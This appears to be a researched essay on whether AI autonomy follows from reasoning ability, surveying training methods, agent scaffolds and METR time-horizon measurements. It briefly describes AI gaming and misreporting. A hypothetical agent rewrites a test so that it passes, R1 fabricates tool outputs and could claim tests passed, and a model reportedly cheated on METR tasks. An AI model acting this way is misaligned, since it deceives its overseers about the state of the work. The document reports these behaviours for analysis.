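# Does autonomous agency need capabilities beyond general reasoning?

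## What would it mean for autonomy to follow from reasoning?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. People can give it a self-contained problem in mathematics, science or short programming and read off the answer. General reasoning is the ability to work through such a problem to a correct answer. People can also connect the model to a computer and give it a goal to pursue on its own. Autonomous agency, or autonomy, is the ability to pursue a goal over many actions in an environment, using what each action reveals, without a person directing it. Models have become better at both over the same few years, which suggests that one ability might bring the other with it. But AI companies spend heavily on training whose only purpose is to make models act, which suggests that autonomy might need separate training.

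### How a model learns to reason

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers train a model. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections until the model is good at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base model" has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but developers have not yet trained it to answer questions or follow instructions.

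All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and a reward makes the better ones more likely. The reward can come from people who compare answers or, for mathematics and code, from a program that checks whether the answer is right. Training with rewards from such programs led to reasoning models.

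Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of research on agents, describe a widely used version of the procedure, group relative policy optimization. The model writes a whole group of answers to the same problem, and the checker gives each one a reward, say 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Each answer then gets a score relative to its group:

score = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

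Suppose the model writes sixteen answers and four are right. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a right answer has a normalized score of about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then makes the text of the right answers more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable, without anyone having to mark the intermediate steps.

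A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, through reinforcement learning of this kind, to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the effect of this training with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without the training answered "a sugar cube" and made up a justification for every line. A reasoning system tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose the coffee bean.

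Models learn this skill in a sheltered setting. The problem contains everything the model needs, nothing changes while the model reasons, and the checker grades a single answer once.

### How a loop turns a model into an agent

An agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. The scaffold, which many engineers call the "harness", is the software that runs the loop, supplies the tools and manages the memory. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on permissions, the current folder and the user's request. The model responds with either a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder, or a final message, which ends the loop. After a tool request, the scaffold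 runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

The model acts only by writing text, and its working memory is the growing record of what it has written and what came back. This record of thoughts, actions and results is called a trajectory. Every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once, and an agent may make hundreds of tool requests in a single run. When the record gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute and continues from there.

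For example, a programmer might ask an agent to fix a bug in the code repository for a shop's website. An automated test is failing because the program charges $20 for a $20 order with the discount code SAVE10, when it should charge $18.

The agent starts by running the tests, since the request doesn't describe the state of the repository. The output shows the failing test and the two prices. The agent searches the files for "discount", opens two out of several hundred, and finds that the program converts whatever the customer types to lowercase before looking it up in a list of valid codes. The list has SAVE10 in capitals. The agent deletes the lowercasing step and runs the tests again. The SAVE10 test passes, but a test that passed before now fails, because an older code is listed as "welcome5" and customers who type it in capitals no longer get the discount. The agent has to connect this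 failure with its own edit, restore the step, and change SAVE10 to lowercase in the list. Every test then passes, and the agent reports that it has finished.

Reasoning plainly did the work in the diagnosis. Why a lookup fails when one side has capitals and the other does not is a short programming puzzle, just the sort of thing on which reasoning models train. Other moments in the job are harder to classify:

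- **Seeing the state of the environment.** Here it arrived as text, which suits a language model. In a program with windows and buttons it would arrive as a picture.
- **Remembering the goal.** The programmer wanted the program repaired. An agent that has lost hold of this after fifty commands could get every test to pass by changing the SAVE10 test to expect $20.
- **Choosing an action.** No amount of thought about discount codes would have replaced opening the right file.
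- **Checking the result.** The first edit looked correct, and only a run of all the tests exposed it.
- **Error recovery**, which means noticing that an earlier step went wrong and correcting it or starting again.

The essay *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, by a researcher who worked on the Qwen models, lists similar demands that pure reasoning models "can mostly avoid", including knowing when to stop thinking and act, and staying coherent over many tool requests.

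Someone who thinks autonomy follows from reasoning could answer such lists by pointing out that test output is text in the prompt, and that "Which file should I open next?" and "Did my last edit cause this?" are questions with better and worse answers. A model that answers hard questions well should therefore be able to answer these easy ones. Those who disagree can reply that an exam supplies the questions, whereas an agent has to think of "Did my last edit cause this?" on its own, in the middle of a long record, at the moment when it matters.

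Liu and colleagues put the structure into a formula. At each step the agent has a history, produces a thought, and then an action:

P(thought and action, given the history) = P(thought, given the history) × P(action, given the history and the thought)

They read the two factors as internal thought and external action. The formula alone cannot settle the dispute, because it is the ordinary product rule of probability and would hold for any system that thinks before it acts. It does help clarify what is in dispute. Reasoning training improves the thoughts that follow one kind of history, a freshly stated problem. Only experiments can show whether it also improves the thoughts that follow a history full of error messages and half-finished edits, and the actions that come after those thoughts.

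The scaffold complicates any such experiment. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue that a test always evaluates a configured system made up of a model, its scaffold, an environment, and the person or institution that delegates the work. They point to SWE-agent, an early programming agent whose designers gave the model better-suited commands for finding, editing and testing code. That interface can materially change results even when the model stays the same. A reasoning model's low score in a crude scaffold may therefore reveal little about the model.

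### Ability, permission and inclination

An agent might leave the discount code broken because it cannot fix it, because its owners do not allow it to, or because it tends not to finish what it starts. Only the first reason, a lack of ability, bears on whether autonomy follows from reasoning, but the three are often confused in discussions of autonomous AI.

Permission is the easiest to set aside. Codex puts a note in the prompt that lists the folders where the agent may write and explains when it must ask before running a command. If the owners tighten those rules, the model does less on its own, but its capabilities don't change. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, compares this with an employee who can do a job alone but still needs approval for it. The paper rates what a system can do and what it may do on separate five-step scales,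 and the capability rating sets the upper limit for the permission rating.

Some researchers use "autonomy" to mean how much an agent is permitted to do without its user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. On this definition, an agent whose only tool is a calculator can be highly autonomous if it runs unattended in the background. A versatile agent that consults its user at every turn is less autonomous, even though it is more capable.

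Inclination is more troublesome. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent's capability to perform an action from its propensity to do so under the conditions of real use, and Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, have given the difference a mathematical form. Their starting point is a standard model from the theory of testing, in which the chance of success rises with capability and never falls:

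P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's capability, b the difficulty of the task and a the steepness of the curve. For a propensity, they multiply a rising curve of this shape by a falling one, so success is likely only when the propensity is within a certain band. In their example, risk aversion, a system chooses badly if it is too reckless or too timid. In experiments with six model families, propensity and capability together predicted results better than either did alone. Persistence looks like the same kind of trait, although they did not test it. An agent with too little persistence gives up at the first broken test, and one with too much keeps repeating a useless command.

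This blurs the boundary with ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". An agent that stops early may lack the ability, or it may not have tried. The practical way to find out is elicitation, which means adjusting the prompts and the scaffold, without retraining, to bring out what the model can already do. If the instruction "continue until every test passes" produces the repair, the ability was there. If no instruction or scaffold helps, it is reasonable to treat the failure as a lack of ability, whatever its inner cause.

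### Four possible answers

Suppose a developer has a model that reasons well but has had no agentic training, meaning no post-training on tasks that take many actions or on recordings of such tasks. How much more would the model need to act autonomously?

Autonomy may require nothing beyond reasoning. If acting well is only reasoning about what to do next, a model that reasons well can already act autonomously, and the loop that runs it adds no further ability. A more cautious view is that the model has the ability but does not use it until someone writes a good scaffold or shows it a modest number of trajectories. Autonomy might instead be a distinct but general ability, like a person's ability to get things done in any office, which a model has to learn by acting but only once. Or it might be a collection of narrow skills, in which case a developer would have to train an agent separately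 to repair code and to handle spreadsheets, through practice at each task.

These views predict different results in three kinds of experiment.

| If autonomy is… | Reasoning training alone | Better scaffold or light agentic training | Heavy agentic training in one domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| free with reasoning | raises success at acting about as much as success at reasoning | adds little | adds little anywhere |
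| latent | raises success at acting only after elicitation or light training | brings a large, cheap jump that soon levels off | adds little beyond the cheap jump |
| distinct but general | leaves success at acting low | helps somewhat | raises success in other domains too |
| a bundle of narrow skills | leaves success at acting low | helps in the domain it covers | raises success in that domain and hardly elsewhere |

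The last column concerns transfer, which is improvement on one kind of task that training on another kind has caused.

The answer could well differ by skill. For example, reading a screen could be a narrow skill and error recovery a general one. The answer could also change over time, since a habit that a weak model has to learn by practice might come naturally to a stronger one. The most obvious evidence is that newer models are better at both reasoning and acting, but this alone can't distinguish between the four views. Under any of them, both abilities would rise if a developer gave each new model more of both kinds of training.

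When a model becomes a good agent after little training, the result needs careful interpretation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, sometimes from as few as 1,000 examples. If a reasoning model becomes a good agent after training on a thousand trajectories, the ability may have been latent, or the trajectories may have transferred skills that another developer had already spent heavily to produce.

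### When is a capability separately fundable?

A capability is separately fundable from another if spending can advance it while doing little for the other, and if it stays low without that spending. To test whether autonomy is separately fundable from reasoning, one would compare models that reason equally well, with and without agentic training, each in the best scaffold anyone can find for it.

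The second condition is harder to meet. Agentic training might raise autonomy sharply this year and still fail to meet it, if next year's better reasoner would have reached the same level without that training. The spending would then only have produced the autonomy sooner. If autonomy comes with reasoning and needs no further training, it fails the condition outright. If it is latent, it fails in practice, because almost anyone who gets the model can add the missing ingredient at little cost. If it is distinct but general, it can meet the condition, but only until somebody pays to develop it once and releases the result. If it is a bundle of narrow skills, it meets the condition most securely, though separately in each domain. How securely depends on the price of RL environments, the simulated workplaces in which developers train agents.

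Some researchers and policymakers would like to favour AI tools that assist people over systems that work by themselves. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes one such tool, a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. The paper breaks agency down into intelligence, the means to act in the world, and goal-directedness, and the design tries to keep the intelligence, restrict the means to act, and remove the go­als. The paper also describes how a user could turn the system back into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal and having a scaffold carry out the answers. How well that would work depends on which of the four views is right. If autonomy can be funded separately, a government or a charity can fund better scientific reasoning without funding agentic training,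 and the improvised agent will be a poor one. If it can't, funding the reasoning also funds the agent, and any limits have to come from controlling who may run such a system and what it may access.

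## How much did reasoning models raise scores on agentic tasks?

The main evidence that autonomy comes with better reasoning is measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human expert when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, answers without a long chain of thought and had a horizon of less than ten minutes. Two years later, the leading models were reasoning models, and METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

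### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measured the length of tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, at three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience were timed on most of the tasks, and the researchers used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks for which they had no human time.

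They then put each model in a scaffold and had it attempt every task about eight times. Each attempt counted as a pass or a fail. For tasks scored on a scale, an attempt passed if its score reached a threshold based on human performance.

Success gets rarer as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task. The fitted a and b are the values that make the model's record of passes and fails most probable. A larger b means the chance of success falls faster as tasks get longer. That chance is 50% where a = b log t, so the time horizon is e^(a/b).

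Suppose a model has a = 3.83 and b = 0.8, with t in minutes. Its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, is e^(3.83/0.8), or about 120 minutes. On the curve, it has a 75% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 25% chance of completing an eight-hour one. For it to succeed 80% of the time, tasks can't be longer than about 21 minutes. This gap is typical of the models Kwa and colleagues studied, whose horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%.

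A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and an agent's chances vary from task to task. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

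The human times also come from people who were new to the job. When METR gave some of its own programming work to contractors, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A task that METR rates at two hours might therefore take someone who already knows the work less than half an hour.

### The series from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview

METR has changed its task suite, so a time horizon means little unless you know which version of the suite it was measured on. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The figures for the two newest models in the table come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR, and from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The ranges in brackets are confidence intervals.

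| Model | Original suite, 170 tasks | Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes (4–18) | 5 minutes (3–10) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes (28–94) | 60 minutes (32–106) |
| o3 | 1.6 hours (0.8–2.8) | 2.0 hours (1.2–3.4) |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours (1.8–21) | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not measured | about 12 hours (5.3–66) |
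| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | not measured | at least 16 hours (8.5–55) |

The growth has also sped up. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025. For models released since 2024, METR's January update gives a doubling time of 109 days on the original suite and 89 days on the new one. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, was clearly above the long-run trend. By the paper's estimate, a gap that large would arise by chance 6 times in 1,000.

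One can make a good case from these results that autonomy follows from reasoning. Models became much better at finishing long jobs on a computer at about the same time as labs began training them to reason at length. Most of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 came from the model rather than from a better scaffold. When METR moved its tests from its own software to a different system, o3's horizon on the new suite was 116 minutes in one and 119 in the other, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57. The tasks are also quite different from exam questions. METR describes the typical long one as debugging a complex system where each repair reveals a new problem, which a model can follow only if it remembers what it has already tried.

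### How much of the rise came with reasoning models?

The horizon was already doubling every seven months before reasoning models existed, so they can't account for the whole rise. A crude estimate of their effect is the growth beyond that earlier trend. About eleven months passed between GPT-4o and o3, long enough for the horizon to triple at the old rate. On the original suite it grew tenfold, which leaves a factor of about three for whatever was new. On the current suite it grew about 24-fold, which leaves a factor of seven or eight. The estimate assumes that GPT-4o was on the trend line, and the large difference between the two suites is a reason not to put much weight on either factor.

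Even that excess may exaggerate the gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do three-minute tasks can nearly do 30-minute ones, but going from 30 minutes to five hours, also a tenfold increase, takes a much larger improvement. GPT-4o's time horizon, five to nine minutes, was within the range where difficulty hardly rises. A modest improvement would have taken its successors past 30 minutes, which would look like a large gain on METR's chart.

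The years after o3 are a better test because the models had left the flat stretch by then. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, revisited his earlier argument that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour horizons by that date. GPT-5 had just reached a little over two hours. He estimated that horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 before that, so progress had sped up but without any very large jump. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 then more than doubled the horizon of Opus 4.5 within a few months. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she already considered her forecasts for software much too conservative.

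### The limits of the ruler

METR's newest figures are much less certain than its older ones. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert, and METR warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When the suite came out, people had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

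In a post on its statistical methods, METR describes how much the result for Opus 4.6 depends on small choices:

- Until March 2026, the fitting procedure contained a mistake that made every curve a little too shallow. Correcting it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The January figures in the table predate the correction.
- About 15% of the tasks are public. Without them, the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 12 hours to about 7. Almost all of the difference comes from research-engineering tasks, on four of which the model did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
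- Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take people only minutes. METR replaced all results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes and fitted the curve again, and the horizon *fell* from 12 hours to 9. Without the easy failures the curve could drop more steeply, so it crossed 50% sooner.

The last of these is strange for a measure of ability, because a better record gave a worse score. It comes from fitting one simple curve to tasks that take anywhere from a second to more than a day. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of the statistical choices, and can often by itself change a horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

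The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that affects all models alike shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. We can safely say that horizons on tasks of this kind have grown very fast, and faster since 2024, but it is much less certain whether Opus 4.6 could handle a day's work or half a day's.

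### What else changed in the models' training

The newer models in the series differ from the older ones in their training on tool use and agentic tasks as well as in how well they reason, so the series doesn't support the view that autonomy needs only general reasoning. When OpenAI released o3, it announced that it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to use tools and to judge when to use them. A month later it introduced codex-1, a version of o3 trained by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks, in which the model could run the tests repeatedly until they passed. In November 2025, OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on agentic tasks in software engineering, mathematics and research. METR measured that model's horizon at just under three hours on the original suite.

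In the discount-code example, much of the agent's autonomy consists of running the tests, reading the failure and trying again. If a company trains a model on exactly this cycle and then finds that it can repair code for hours, the result shows little about what the model could have done with reasoning alone. From o3 onward, two kinds of training together produced the rise in METR's series, and their effects can't be separated using the series.

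The contents of METR's suite make this worse, because they are mainly programming tasks that a program can score, much like the tasks that are easiest to use for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for acceleration on several measures and found it on three, concentrated in programming and mathematics. The labs had deliberately targeted these fields, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI saw no such acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no external tools and that, it suggests, recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. If better reasoning improved performance on everything, one would expect some acceleration there too. This evidence is weak, however, because the test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change in pace reliably.

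A cleaner comparison needs either models trained to reason but not to act, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, or a way to vary only the reasoning.

### The same model with thinking on and off

Many recent models can work with or without a long chain of thought, so the effect of long reasoning can be tested while keeping the rest of the model the same. If acting well consists mostly of reasoning about what to do next, a model should be a much worse agent without a long chain of thought.

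Reasoning seems to have raised the scores of OpenAI's models on agentic tasks. In its launch announcement for GPT-5, OpenAI reported that the model scored 74.9% with thinking and 52.8% without on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an agent can fix real bugs in open-source software. But GPT-5 in ChatGPT consisted of a reasoning model and a separate, faster model, with a program that chose between them. The two scores may therefore come from two models with different training, in which case the 22-point gap can't be attributed entirely to thinking.

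Unlike GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 got their best reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, without extended thinking. When Anthropic announced the models in May 2025, it reported the higher of the scores with and without thinking for each test. On SWE-bench Verified, these were 72.5% for Opus 4 and 72.7% for Sonnet 4. Thinking did raise Opus 4's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, from 33.9% to 75.5%. Without extended thinking, then, the two models were much worse at mathematics but still repaired software about as well as GPT-5 did with thinking on.

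The models relied heavily on a long chain of thought for mathematics but not for programming, which counts against the view that acting is just applied reasoning. The natural explanation is that Anthropic had trained them so thoroughly on programming that they no longer needed to reason through each step.

There are other explanations. An agent can do some of its thinking in the sentence or two it writes before each command, and the command's output often settles a question that a model without tools would have to reason through. If Opus 4 can run the tests, it has less need to work out in advance whether its edit is correct. Switching off extended thinking also leaves in place whatever the model learned from being trained to reason. The comparison therefore measures how much long reasoning helps during the task, but not how much training in reasoning contributed to the model's ability to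 act.

The two companies' results are also hard to compare directly because they use different scaffolds and let the models write different amounts of text between commands. The figures establish only that a model can do well on a common agentic benchmark without a long chain of thought. They don't establish whether it could have reached that level without any training in reasoning.

### Where things stood in late 2026

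By the summer of 2026 METR had largely run out of hard tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it focused on poorly chosen measures of success. The same month, METR declined to give a firm time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in what Metavert describes as a case of cheating. If an agent passes tasks by cheating, its score is a poor measure of the length of work it can do honestly, so a time horizon now depends partly on whether the model is inclined to cheat.

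Progress has not slowed since. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and considered it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. On November 20, METR published new measurements on longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). In a news report on the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) writes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR had found about the same pace for the period since 2024. The human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, so "a week" is less precise than the hours in the original paper.

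The new suite also includes work that no program can grade. In one task, models had to design an evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff judged the results. None was good enough to use, although Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came close. A year earlier, every model had been far below the standard. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, even though that task gives them the whole problem at once and requires no long series of actions. Part of what keeps the latest models from working alone may therefore be weak judgement, which training on checkable problems hasn't fixed in either their reasoning or their acting.

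Tests on real office work also suggest that a model can lead on general ability and still not be reliable enough to work unsupervised. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models with the highest scores on its general index of AI capabilities, which combines results from many benchmarks.

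The sharpest criticism of METR's series is *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares the series with data OpenAI and Google have released on their internal use of AI. Naam estimates that the 80% success horizon on real internal work is about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google. Horizons extrapolated from the METR series for the same models are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He concludes that METR's charts badly overstate what AI can do at work.

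Some of that gap could come from how task time is measured. METR uses the time a capable newcomer would take, and on METR's own code newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If the companies use the time of employees who know the project, the same model could have an 80% horizon of several hours by METR's measure and well under an hour by theirs. The extrapolation also adds error, because it infers horizons from general benchmark scores and METR did not measure them directly. The rest of the gap probably reflects a real difference between tidy and untidy tasks. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, though performance on those tasks was improving at a similar rate.

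## What happened when models that reason well had not been trained to act?

Around the start of 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models that come close to isolating the effect of reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 answers directly, and DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model built from the same base model. Neither seems to have had much training as an agent. R1 was barely a better agent than V3, though it should have been far better if reasoning alone were enough for autonomy.

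### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (March 2025) covers 76 tasks, nearly all of which V3 had also attempted. Seven are open-ended research problems in machine learning. The other 69 belong to 27 families of related tasks, mostly in cybersecurity, AI research, software engineering and self-replication (the skills an AI system would need to copy itself onto other machines). The tasks take experts between five minutes and eight hours. Every task requires the agent to run commands and respond to the results, rather than give a single answer.

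Both models worked in a scaffold called Triframe. At each step, the model writes a plan, then proposes three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it. It rates each command twice on a scale from −2 to 2, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average rating.

R1 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people slightly over 35 minutes, compared with slightly under 33 minutes for V3. At the long-run rate of progress that Kwa and colleagues measured, that gap amounts to about two and a half weeks. METR also scored six of the machine-learning problems separately, and on those R1 was only marginally better than V3 and about level with GPT-4o.

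R1's better reasoning helped much more on self-contained problems than on tasks that required changing existing code. METR points to DeepSeek's own results, in which R1 beat V3 by 30 percentage points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and by 38 on Codeforces, which draws on programming contests. The gain was only 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and 3 on Aider-Polyglot, which tests edits to code in several languages.

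The records of R1's attempts suggest why. Sometimes R1 wrote a tool request in the middle of its chain of thought, made up the output and carried on. It sometimes returned no command, or several, when its instructions called for exactly one. It also recovered poorly from errors. It repeatedly tried and failed to debug its own code, and METR thought it might have done better by starting over.

The invented outputs make sense, because a model that is learning to reason never has to stop writing and wait for an outside result. In the discount-code example, an agent with this habit could make up passing test results instead of running the tests, then reason correctly from those results and conclude that it had finished.

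METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes a model that was good at programming and answering questions but "struggled with agency". It sometimes repeated the same action a very large number of times and tended to behave like a chatbot. METR guessed that even basic post-training for agency could improve the model considerably, and later made the same guess about DeepSeek-R1.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

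R1's score may understate its ability. METR spent less than a week adjusting the scaffold, and R1 improved noticeably in that time. R1 had no built-in format for requesting tools, so it had to write its commands in specially marked blocks of text, and some of its failures came from not doing this properly. The scaffold also deleted R1's chains of thought after each step, which helped on the practice tasks but kept R1 from building on what it had worked out earlier.

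V3 had some of the same handicaps, though. It also had to write its commands in marked blocks, and METR put less work into eliciting its abilities than those of other models. Poor elicitation could explain why both scores were low, but it explains less convincingly why they were so close.

The time horizon may understate the difference. Both models were near the 30-minute mark, where difficulty starts to rise steeply according to Fithian's analysis, so a real improvement could add only a few minutes. But METR found an even smaller gap between R1 and V3 on a different set of tasks.

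OpenAI's models are not a clear counterexample. The reasoning model o1-preview was much better than GPT-4o at the same kind of work, but GPT-4o was well behind V3, and o1-preview was still slightly behind R1. OpenAI has also not published enough about its training for anyone to attribute the whole improvement to reasoning.

The results from this pair of models make it hard to believe that autonomy came automatically with reasoning in models of that generation, but one pair can't establish a general law. The results also don't show whether R1 had a latent ability that a better scaffold would have brought out.

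### A better scaffold for o1

METR had seen something like a latent ability a few months earlier, in tests of an early version of o1. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) summarises the results. In a simple scaffold, o1 seemed to do worse than an existing public model. METR then adapted the scaffold, partly by having o1 choose among six options at each step. In the new scaffold, o1 did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model, had done in the simple one, and about as well as people given two hours per task.

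The two hours are the time limit people were given, whatever the length of the task, not a time horizon. In the later time-horizon series, o1's time horizon was about 40 minutes.

Even in the better scaffold, about 70% of o1's failures looked spurious, for instance because it had used a tool incorrectly. METR did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training. It therefore did not treat the score as an upper limit on o1's abilities. If an agent fails 50 of 100 attempts and 35 of those failures are spurious, fixing them could raise its success rate from 50% to as much as 85%, though some of those attempts might still fail for other reasons. In METR's tests of o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, the models had also scored no better than the best public model, and METR could not confidently set an upper limit for them either.

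o1 also succeeded at a task that METR had never seen a public model complete. The agent had to work out the hidden rules of a simulated environment by observing it and experimenting. Here strong reasoning evidently did help with acting, once o1 could get as far as using it.

This is good evidence that o1 had abilities that a crude scaffold concealed, but weaker evidence that those abilities came from reasoning training. Generating six options and picking the best uses more computation at every step and could help almost any model. V3, which was not a reasoning model, also improved significantly when METR replaced its basic scaffold with Triframe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had only the simple scaffold in the comparison with o1.

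In OpenAI's hacking tests, a nearly final version of o1 often had good insights but sometimes executed them poorly, and it sometimes failed to change strategy when its first one didn't work. It had 12 attempts at each challenge, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. It solved 46% of the high-school challenges, 13% of the university ones and 13% of the professional ones. The earlier o1-preview had solved 50%, 25% and 16%. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to o1-preview's better instruction-following.

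Later models lost some of this sensitivity to the scaffold. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR used its standard scaffold for most models in the series but had to modify it slightly for o1 and o1-preview. Their successor o3, which OpenAI had trained to use tools, got almost the same time horizon in two different scaffolds. This training had probably replaced some of the work that engineers did by hand for o1.

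### School mathematics with the facts hidden

METR's tasks are hard in many ways at once, so a failure could still come from weak programming or missing knowledge. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *GSM-Agent*, removed most of that uncertainty by making the reasoning very easy. They took word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and separated each question from the facts needed to answer it. They then stored each fact as its own document in a single database.

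Suppose the question is how many books a certain shelf holds. One document mentions 20 books at the top and another mentions 40 at the bottom. The agent is given only the question and has to find both documents among more than 32,000. One tool returns the five documents closest to a query, and another fetches the next five. The researchers removed the main character's name from the text of 30% of the documents so that an agent couldn't find everything just by searching for the name. They also kept only problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could solve when given all the relevant documents.

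These are some of the results, averaged over samples of 100 problems:

| Model | Correct answers | Tool requests per problem | Found every relevant document |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68% | 13.3 | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 10.0 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 7.4 | 42% |
| Grok-4 | 53% | 7.2 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 2.9 | 25% |
| Kimi K2 | 37% | 5.4 | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 1.9 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19% | 0.9 | 8% |

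GPT-5 scored about 33 percentage points lower than when it had the documents from the start. DeepSeek-V3 scored up to 80 points lower and averaged fewer than one tool request per problem, so it must often have answered without looking anything up. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong reasoning model, but it usually stopped after about three requests.

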